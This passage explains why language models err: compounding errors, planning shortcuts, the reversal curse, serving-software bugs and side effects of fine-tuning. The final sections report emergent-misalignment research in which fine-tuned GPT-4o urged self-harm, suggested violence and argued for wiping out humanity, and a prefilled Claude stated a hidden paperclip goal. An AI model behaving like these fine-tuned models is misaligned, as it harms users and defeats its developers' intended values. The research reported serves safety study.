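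These experiments show that models defend a wrong answer, but not that seeing errors makes them worse at the next step. Sinha and colleagues tested that with a multi-turn version of their adding task. Each turn gave the model one more word, and the model had to reply with the new total without showing its working. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

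Accuracy on individual turns also fell, even though a reply counted as correct if it added the new number properly to a total that was wrong because of earlier errors. To test whether the conversation's length or its errors caused the decline, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes.

Even with no errors in the history, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, and the more errors the history contained, the worse they did. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they still did worse when it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model is most likely to continue a conversation full of wrong totals with another wrong total because of the same tendency that lets it learn from examples in a prompt.

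The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning in each turn, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct results rather than likely continuations. It also trains a model on text the model itself wrote, including its mistakes, which teacher forcing never does. Another possible reason is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that didn't reason, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

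*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that errors led to more errors in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 1.71.

Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable holds only for the relative rise in false claims over the course of an answer. On one benchmark, the rate of false claims rose by 14% in the smallest model's answers, from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end. In the 32-billion-parameter model's answers, it rose by 153%, from 11% to about 28%. The larger model was still much more accurate at the end of its answers than the smaller one was at the start. Part of the rise may come from the order of the claims, since the best-known facts tend to come first.

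Chakrabarti also tried suppressing tokens on which a model's disagreement with a more capable one was unusually large or small, while keeping the average disagreement the same. The method was applied wherever the two models disagreed strongly, and it removed 35–74% of the later false claims. This is good evidence that choices made during generation contribute to the errors, although the more capable model's knowledge may also have helped.

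How far an error spreads probably depends on the kind of text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that an early error does less damage in code, where each part depends mostly on nearby parts, than in poetry, where any line may depend on all the others.

### Planning a path

In all these cases, a model might have learned good probabilities and then gone wrong because of its own output. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that training itself can fail. The model receives a map with several separate paths from one starting point and has to write out the path to a given goal.

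Suppose one path runs from 7 through 3 and 9 to 4, and another from 7 through 5 and 1 to 8. The prompt lists the connections in random order (5→1, 3→9, 7→5, 9→4, 1→8, 7→3) and gives 7 as the start and 8 as the goal. The correct answer is "7 5 1 8". The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal, because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid this. When it predicts the "1" in a training example, the text already contains the correct "5", so it only needs to look up the connection that begins with 5. The same lookup works for every later number. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

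The trick can't produce the "5", because two connections begin with 7. To predict that number, the model has to trace the path back from the goal, and once it has learned the trick, it can learn to do this only from this one token. Tracing the path takes several lookups in a row, and one wrong lookup spoils the result. If there were ten candidate operations for each of three lookups, only one of the 1,000 combinations would be right, and getting two lookups right would be no better than getting none. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) shows that the remaining problem is at least as hard to learn as parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Parity is similarly hard because changing any one digit reverses the answer.

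Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pre-trained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which isn't a transformer) on 200,000 examples each. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training examples, but on new maps of the same shape they found the right path about as often as random guessing would, for example half the time when there were two paths. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it was the right one, so they had evidently learned only to continue a path once it was started.

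Two changes to the training confirmed the explanation. In one, the models had to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, so that every number was a simple lookup. Even models trained from scratch then did far better. They still wrote one token at a time and were still trained on ordinary next-token prediction, so neither of these caused the failure on its own. The failure also depended on the answer starting with the hardest token.

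The other change hid the correct earlier numbers during training, so the model had to predict the entire path from the map alone. This was often so hard that the models failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier maps they also solved new ones. In one run that the researchers examined closely, the model learned the later numbers before the earlier ones, as if it were working backwards from the goal.

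Predicting several tokens at once helps for the same reason. A model that has to predict both "5" and "1" immediately after "7" can't use the "5" to look up the "1". *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that this kind of training succeeds where next-token training fails. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models trained this way failed on maps with five paths of length five. Only a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens got every answer right.

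Changing the training text can also work. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts a later point on the path into the training examples, before the path itself. From these examples, a pre-trained model learned to generate such a point itself and then find a path to it.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) presents the most serious challenge to the original interpretation. It shows that very small transformers could learn the task with teacher forcing after minor changes, such as naming any point on the path as the goal, instead of always the last one, or mixing paths of different lengths. Both changes create shorter versions of the problem, from which the model can learn one lookup at a time. Neither prevents the Clever Hans cheat, so the cheat can't be the whole reason for the failure.

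Frydenlund also doubts that the task measures planning. In some experiments, the model first had to write out the first and last point of every path. It identified both sets of points but couldn't match the first points to the last, even though this requires no choice between paths. The model seems to struggle to trace a path at all. Frydenlund's solutions worked less well on larger maps, so they don't fully solve the problem.

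I think this makes the task a convincing example of a narrow failure. A model trained to predict the next token can miss a simple solution when its training examples offer a shortcut for nearly every token and include no easier versions of the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with novels, where an author may plan the ending before writing the opening, but they haven't tested this. Ordinary text contains problems of many sizes, which should help, and a reasoning model can trace the path backwards in its working before it answers.

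### Facts learned in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this kind of failure, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A".

They tested it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts, so that the model couldn't have seen them in the other order. The name always came first for some invented people, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for others. Each type had 30 facts, each written in 30 wordings.

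When the description came before the name in training, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time and never gave the right name. In that case, it assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better, and neither did models also trained on other facts stated in both orders.

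The researchers also tested GPT-4 on real people by asking it to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It named the parent correctly 79% of the time. When given the same parents and asked to name their celebrity child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This test is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each name came first in the training text. The parents are also much less famous than their children, so GPT-4 may not have recognised their names. Llama 1 models without any post-training showed the same gap, so training to protect people's privacy can't fully explain it.

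The models easily conclude that B is A when the prompt contains "A is B", but they have trouble when they learned "A is B" during training and must recall it in reverse.

A very simple model shows why training might store facts in one direction. Treat each name as a single token, and let $Y_{c,A}$ be the score that token $A$ gives to token $c$ as the next token. If the training text contains $A$ followed by $B$, the loss for predicting $B$ changes with these scores as follows:

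$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{c,A}}=p_c-y_c,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{c,B}}=0$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if $c$ is $B$ and 0 otherwise. Training raises $Y_{B,A}$, the score for predicting $B$ from $A$, but doesn't change $Y_{A,B}$, the score for predicting $A$ from $B$. Berglund and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in real models, where the update adds information about $B$ to the network's representation of $A$, but the loss doesn't require it to add information about $A$ to the representation of $B$.

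### Reversed text and diffusion models

If this is right, training the model on both orders should solve the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text once forwards and once backwards, keeping names and similar phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary ones. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't prevent a model from using a fact in both directions if it has trained in both. Golovneva and colleagues add that more text won't be enough, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

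Other training methods also reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained with a different objective, scored about 80% on a reversal test on which Llama scored zero. A new fine-tuning method raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

Diffusion language models are a more radical alternative because they don't have to write from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, introduced LLaDA, a transformer with 8 billion parameters that learns to fill in blanks. For each training text, they chose a random share $t$ between 0 and 1, hid each token with that probability, and had the model predict all the hidden tokens from those still visible on either side:

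$$L(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\text{visible tokens})\right]$$

LLaDA starts a reply with only blanks and predicts them all at once. It then keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident ones, turns the rest back into blanks and repeats the process. LLaDA performed about as well as Llama 3 8B on many standard tests. By December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) had scaled such models to 100 billion parameters.

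Nie and colleagues tested reversal by giving models a line of a poem and asking for the next or the previous line. The table compares their results with some other reversal tests, including two described below:

| Test | Model | Usual or trained direction | Reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented facts, description first | GPT-3 | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Lines of poems | GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Lines of poems | LLaDA | 48.8% | 42.4% |
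| Parents and children | LLaDA with further training | 92.0% | 24.9% or 46.7% |
| Pairs of letters | One-layer next-token model | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Pairs of letters | One-layer diffusion model | 99.3% | 43.1% |

LLaDA was almost as good at producing previous lines as next lines. Its gap between the two was smaller than GPT-4o's mostly because it was much worse than GPT-4o at next lines. On previous lines, it beat GPT-4o by only 8 points. The two models also differ in size and training text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of writing order.

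He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, dispute that diffusion solves the problem. They trained LLaDA further on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". It then correctly answered 92.0% of questions asking for A's parent, but only 46.7% of those asking "Who is B's child?" and 24.9% of those asking "Whose parent is B?".

Much of this failure may be due to unfamiliar wording rather than to reversing the fact. LLaDA also got only 24.5% right on "Whose child is A?", which goes in the trained direction but uses different words. He and colleagues blame several features of the training, including hiding only part of a name. Their remedy raised the two reverse scores by just 3.1 and 1.4 points, so most of the problem remains unexplained.

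Jeon, Shin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026). They trained one-layer models on pairs of letters that always appeared in the same order. When tested in the reverse order, the next-token model never succeeded, while the diffusion model succeeded 43.1% of the time on sequences of ten tokens.

Learning to fill in blanks doesn't fully explain this result. Hiding the first name in "A is B" teaches the model to predict A when the blank comes before B, but the reverse question puts the blank after B. Jeon and colleagues argue that the knowledge carries over because the network uses the same stored link from B to A in both cases. In the simple model above, this link is $Y_{A,B}$, the score that next-token training left unchanged. The position of the blank affects only how much attention B receives.

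They tested this by changing how the network represents position. Accuracy in reverse fell from 43.1% to 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the stored information, and rose to 99.8% with one that only adds a distance penalty to the attention scores. The training objective was the same each time, so the network's design also strongly affects whether a model can use a fact in both directions.

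In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2025) also look for the cause in the network. They suggest that a transformer represents the same person or thing inconsistently in different roles, and mixes up its representations of different things. Their alternative design uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, the approach LeCun favours, which predicts internal representations instead of tokens. It overcame the reversal curse without training on reversed data or letting the network see later tokens. If this result holds in larger models, hiding later tokens during training isn't enough to cause the curse.

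## Gibberish caused by faulty serving software

The failures explained so far can happen even when the computer carries out the model's calculations correctly. Faulty serving software can introduce errors into those calculations and make even a sound model write nonsense, as happened with ChatGPT in 2024 and Claude in 2025.

### ChatGPT on 20 February 2024

On 20 February 2024, people using GPT-4 in ChatGPT began to get answers that became incoherent partway through. Bathgate's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why* describes replies that mixed English and Spanish, and an answer to a coding question that included the phrase "let's keep the line as if AI in the room". Language Log's *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024) reprinted an answer to "What is a computer?" that included the words "a mouse of science". A reader of that blog compared the output to Wernicke's aphasia, a disorder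 in which people speak fluently but make little sense. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) includes another sample, which contained the invented word "grasp-turn-tooth".

Many users guessed that OpenAI had set the temperature too high, which was reasonable because a high temperature can make a model's text incoherent. One user whom Bathgate quotes described output at temperatures above 1.5 as "almost completely unstable", and TechRadar's *ChatGPT is broken again and it's being even creepier than usual* reported that paying users made the same guess.

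OpenAI found a different cause, a bug introduced by an optimisation. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) reports that "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations". A kernel here is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics chip (GPU). The company identified the problem within seven minutes of first announcing an investigation and reported normal service about seven and a half hours later.

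OpenAI didn't publish which kernel was at fault or how large the errors were. One Language Log reader mentioned a theory that the software divided by the wrong number after the number of GPUs changed. If something like that happened, the guess about temperature was closer than it seems. Accidentally halving every token's score has exactly the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 2, so nobody could have told the two apart just by reading the output. In the example of the dog, either one would raise the probability of "car" from 0.10 to 0.19.

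The useful part of OpenAI's explanation is about kernels and GPU configurations, because it identifies what had changed. OpenAI also wrote that language models work by "randomly sampling words based in part on probabilities", but that was equally true the day before, when ChatGPT worked normally.

### Three faults in Claude

*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar episode in much more detail. Anthropic runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon Trainium chips and Google TPUs. Between August and early September 2025, three separate faults made some of the models' answers worse.

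The first bug began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests sent many more to the same servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, they received 16% of all Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used the coding tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

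A user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix to all platforms two weeks later. The company doesn't explain why servers meant for long texts gave worse answers to short ones.

The second fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on its TPU servers on 25 August. An optimisation meant to save time occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters could then appear in the middle of an English answer, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change. The postmortem doesn't give the share of requests affected.

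The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. A software update on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) triggered it. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and suspects it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

### How the likeliest token disappeared

The compiler fault had a long history. Claude models are too large for one chip, so the software spreads them over tens of chips or more. To apply top-p sampling, the software has to compare token probabilities calculated on different chips.

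The model calculated these probabilities in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. TPUs handle some operations faster in 32 bits, so the compiler converted those operations and left the others in 16 bits. As a result, two steps that should have agreed on the most likely token could use slightly different numbers. Suppose one step finds a highest score of 20.06, and the next keeps only tokens that score at least that much. If the second step uses a 16-bit copy of that score, rounded to 20.0, it will discard the best token.

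In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to mixed-precision arithmetic and rewrote the sampling code. They also removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

But the workaround had been hiding another bug. To find the most likely tokens quickly, the software used an operation called approximate top-k, which may miss some less likely candidates but should reliably find the best ones. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the server processes together), it sometimes returned completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token.

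An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the model considers only five tokens:

| Next token | Correct probability | Probability if "Paris" is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.95 | 0 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| a | 0.015 | 0.30 |
| Lyon | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| located | 0.005 | 0.10 |

Without "Paris", every remaining token becomes 20 times as likely. Top-p sampling at 0.99 would normally exclude "located", but now all four remaining tokens are needed to reach the threshold. Lowering the temperature to 0 wouldn't help either, because the program would then always write "the".

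The damage from losing the most likely token depends on how probable that token was. After "She picked up the", the most likely word might have a probability of only 0.2. Losing it would make each alternative 1.25 times as likely, and no reader would notice. In computer code there is often only one correct next token, so the same fault could easily break the program.

### Why the faults took weeks to find

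The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the affected one, and even on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on. They eventually reproduced it in a short piece of code that gave correct results on ordinary processors (CPUs) but not on TPUs. This is strong evidence that the operation itself was faulty, regardless of what Claude had learned in training.

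It is weaker evidence about which bad answers the bug caused. Anthropic reversed the update for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, and for Opus 3 on 12 September because users' complaints about that model were consistent with the bug. It also reversed the update for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers never reproduced the bug there. The company then switched to an exact version of top-k, which no longer slowed the servers as much as it once had.

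When complaints began in early August, Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its benchmarks didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In the example above, a model that has wrongly written "the" can still continue with "city of Paris".

The problem was also hard to detect because it affected a small share of requests. Suppose Anthropic had run a benchmark of 1,000 questions on its public servers in early August, and Claude normally got 80% right. At the 0.8% error rate, about eight questions would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight, its score would have dropped by only about 0.6 points, and chance alone typically moves such a score by more than a point.

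Anthropic's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers didn't immediately connect them with a routing change made that day, which had seemed ordinary.

### Different answers at temperature 0

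Even at temperature 0, a properly working server can give different answers to the same prompt, so engineers can't assume that a difference between two runs means there is a fault.

The underlying reason is rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order in which its numbers are added. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

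Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) largely rejects the common assumption that the order varies because a GPU does many calculations at once and some happen to finish first. When the lab repeated a matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

The lab instead blames batch size, the number of user requests a server processes together. The server's kernels divide up long sums differently depending on that number, so the answer to one person's prompt can depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users.

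To test this, the lab asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", while the other eight said "New York City". When the lab replaced the kernels with versions that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, so batch size was the cause in this test. The lab's improved version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which helps explain why companies might not use it.

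Greater precision also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, and found that 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), Du, Khan and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation, which recalculates the final scores in 32 bits only when the leading candidates are close. On one type of GPU, this raised the share of answers that matched exactly between two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 percentage points, but it did not help with batches of eight or more.

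Normal rounding differences are unlikely to cause gibberish, because they usually matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), they determine whether a list of ingredients continues with "eggs" or "butter", both of which make sense.

Small numerical differences can cause more trouble in reinforcement learning, where one program often writes the answers and another updates the model. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, such differences between the two programs made the reward collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the lab corrected for the differences or removed them.

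### Later cases

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's search for the cause. A team tested each type of hardware, found slightly worse results on some older machines, and removed those machines. It also ruled out prompt changes and web search as causes, and found no single large fault.

The Codex team found that a bug in constrained sampling made some answers switch languages mid-sentence, in one case from English to Korean. Constrained sampling restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model continued them badly. This affected under 0.25% of sessions. Claude had shown much the same symptom a few weeks earlier because of wrong probabilities, so a sudden change of language isn't enough to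 identify the fault.

Two cases from 2026 involve the cache, where a server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. Users of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, reported garbled text, rare characters and repetition during complex coding tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, the company's engineers couldn't reproduce these faults under normal test conditions. When they simulated the live service and increased the load, 3 to 5 requests in 10,000 went wrong.

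One group of Zhipu's machines processed the prompts and another generated the answers. Under heavy load, the software sometimes reused part of the cache memory before an earlier transfer into it had finished. A second bug let the model read stored data before it had fully loaded. The engineers made the software wait in both cases, and the errors became much rarer. A corrupted cache can therefore cause repetition too, a cause that explanations of loops based on training or decoding miss.

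The other case exposed private data. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus*, reports that between 27 August and 9 September, 155 answers from GLM-5.3 on Cloudflare's servers contained text from other customers' requests. This happened only with prompts of more than 681,280 tokens, which was all that the cache on the machines processing them could hold. Cloudflare had allowed prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens. It knew that this was more than the cache could hold, but expected SGLang, the open-source serving software it used, to reject prompts that were too long. A customer who received such an answer might easily have mistaken the strange text for a hallucination.

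Complaints that a model has got worse can have causes other than the serving software. In spring 2026, Claude Code users again reported worse answers, and Anthropic again had trouble separating their complaints from normal variation. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) rules out the serving software and attributes the decline to three changes to the product. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another accidentally deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The third was an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic tested its instructions by removing them line by line, and in one evaluation both models tested performed 3% worse with this one in place.

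## Habits and hostility that spread from fine-tuning

When developers teach a model something narrow after pre-training, much more of its behaviour can change. ChatGPT picked up a habit of mentioning goblins this way, and several models began recommending crimes after researchers trained them to write insecure code.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins and asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

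The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI then looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the instructions for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. This personality produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The ratio between its rate of mentions per response and the rate everywhere else was therefore

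$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}\approx 78$$

OpenAI points out that an internet trend for goblins should have affected all the personalities more evenly. But the ratio doesn't show that training caused the difference. It could also come from the instructions, which asked for playful language, or from the users, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games.

The company used its coding tool Codex to compare answers that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The post doesn't give the size of the difference in scores.

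Comparing answers to the same task shows that the reward didn't simply favour certain topics. But the reward may not have responded to the words themselves, because an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would test whether the word itself affected the reward, but OpenAI doesn't report such a test. It also doesn't explain why the reward favoured creatures over other kinds of playfulness.

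Even a slight preference can have a large effect. If training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as in the formula for InstructGPT, the best possible result is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that a creature adds 0.2 to an answer's reward and that $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, is 0.1. Answers with a creature then become $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely relative to equally good answers without one. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it used this penalty.)

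### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

The same formula implies that a reward given only for Nerdy answers needn't change any others. For every other prompt, $R$ contains no bonus for creatures, so the ideal model would mention them as rarely as before. But the same parameters produce all the answers, so changing them for one kind of prompt can affect the rest.

OpenAI therefore tracked mentions of goblins during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. For example, if mentions rose from 10 to 50 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 to 5 without them. This would be expected if training had raised the goblin token's score by about the same amount in every context, because under the softmax function, adding 1.6 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about five, whatever the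 other scores are.

The company inferred that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, but other rewards were presumably active in the same training run, and the post doesn't describe a second run without the Nerdy reward for comparison.

It also proposes a feedback loop in which the reward makes the model mention goblins more often, some of its answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learns the habit from them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

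OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned goblins less often. Because this removed the personality's instructions without retraining the model, the drop confirms that the instructions led the model to mention goblins, but not that the reward had taught it to. For later models, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but it had already started training GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex against mentioning them.

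The feedback loop could explain the rise in GPT-5.5, but nobody has published a measurement of how much the fine-tuning examples contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. If so, the reward may have amplified an existing habit.

### Hostile answers after training on insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security vulnerability. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to make money and argued for wiping out humanity (recounted in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with the values developers intended.

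To measure misalignment, Betley and colleagues had another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to the 48 questions that Betley's team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of the model's general behavior, because the team had picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

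As a control, the researchers trained another model on the same vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Learning to write insecure code therefore isn't enough to make GPT-4o hostile, and the explanation has to account for the effect of the request.

### Characters learned from human writing

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest statement of one such explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit it to many earlier writers. To predict human writing well, a model has to predict what different people and fictional characters would write. Pre-training therefore teaches it to imitate many characters, or personas. Post-training then makes the model usually answer as one of them, a helpful assistant.

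On this account, each fine-tuning example is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. This could work roughly like Bayes' rule, which McCoy and colleagues applied to cipher messages. After each example, a character's probability depends on how likely it was beforehand and how likely that character would be to give the example's answer.

Suppose there are only three possible characters: a careful programmer, a careless one and a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, they insert a vulnerability without mentioning it 1%, 20% and 80% of the time. With invented starting probabilities, a few examples are enough to reverse the order:

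| Insecure answers seen | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 58% | 18% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 15% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 4.5% | 95% |

If the user asks for vulnerable code to show in class, all three characters would supply it. The answer then doesn't help identify which one wrote it, so the probabilities stay at 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%. This matches the control experiment. A real network changes its parameters in small steps and doesn't keep a list of characters, so the calculation only illustrates the reasoning behind this explanation.

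The same explanation applies to cases without malice. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. A writer who uses the old names probably lived at that time. Marks and colleagues also started a reply for Claude Opus 4 by writing that it should be careful not to reveal its secret goal, and the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. Stories and essays about dangerous AI often use this example, and it is hard to imagine post-training that would reward such a goal.

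These results were all known before Marks and colleagues wrote, so the account fits them but did not predict them. Researchers test the account more strongly when they look for the characters inside the network or change the text a model could have learned them from.

### Looking for the character inside the network

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of the first kind, carried out at OpenAI. The researchers first showed that training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers. Every set of incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers didn't. After training on bad advice about cars, for instance, the model suggested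 that someone who needed money rob a bank.

To see what had changed inside the network, they used a sparse autoencoder, the tool that had revealed features for known and unknown names. Of its 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o by adding its vector to the model's internal vectors, a technique called steering. Ten of these features produced the strongest misalignment.

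The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responded mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters in the web text they examined, and to prompts that try to get a chatbot to play an unrestricted persona. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. Several of the other nine features related to sarcasm.

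Reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers produced the same effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model, even though the rewards gave it no malicious text to copy. In its reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a different persona, such as a "bad boy".

Anthropic researchers developed a simpler method, persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Software turns the description of a trait, such as "evil", into prompts that bring the trait out and prompts that suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal vectors in the two conditions:

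$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

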